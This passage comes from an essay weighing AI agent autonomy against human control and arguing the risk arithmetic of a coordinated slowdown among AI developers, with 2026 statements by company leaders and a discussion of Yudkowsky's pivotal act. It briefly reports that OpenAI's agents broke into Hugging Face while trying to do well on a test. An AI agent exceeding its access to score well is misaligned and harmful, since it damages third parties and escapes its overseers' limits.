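The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, by contrast, uses an AI model that only predicts the weather, which it began running alongside its conventional model in February 2025. The ability to send emails or pursue goals would add little, since the customer wants a forecast. Gwern's argument seems strongest for jobs that consist of many small actions and weakest for jobs that produce an answer, such as a forecast.

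Drexler offers another reason why people might keep some control. He expects machines to take over tactical decisions where speed matters, such as guiding missiles. For strategic decisions, an AI that could choose well could also offer people a short list of excellent options, and even a leader in a hurry could pick one. This fits fairly well with how Claude Code's users behaved, since they rejected whole plans much more often than single requests.

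The commercial case for agents also leaves out some of the costs to third parties. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test, and Hugging Face had to deal with the damage. If developers had to pay for all such harm, a slower tool would sometimes be cheaper. Otherwise, competition will probably favour autonomy even where the total cost is higher.

### If builders slow down together

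If all five developers cooperate and cut their risk from 10% to 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 41% to about 5%. If four do so and one stays at 10%, the chance is about 14%. A single holdout therefore nearly triples the risk, but the other four still remove most of the original danger without any pivotal act.

Time alone doesn't achieve this. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion wrote that a six-year delay is enough if people also have a plan that succeeds when they get six years. Garrabrant thought it might take twenty years of work to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. A pause of a few months would be too short for that, but it could be long enough to filter training data or repeat a safety test.

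In 2026 the heads of the largest AI developers debated whether to slow down. "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat.

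Evaluators can help people find out what a system does, but they don't by themselves slow anyone down. There was also no general halt in development, though the pace may have slowed somewhat. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and by December AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Even a modest agreement would make more designs practical. Yudkowsky's first group has six months, so it can't use a safer design that takes a year longer to build. If its rivals agreed to wait another year, it could use that design. With a longer and more reliable agreement, the first system might not have to stop anybody. Its builders could then give it an ordinary job, such as designing materials, and leave out every dangerous ability that only the pivotal act required.
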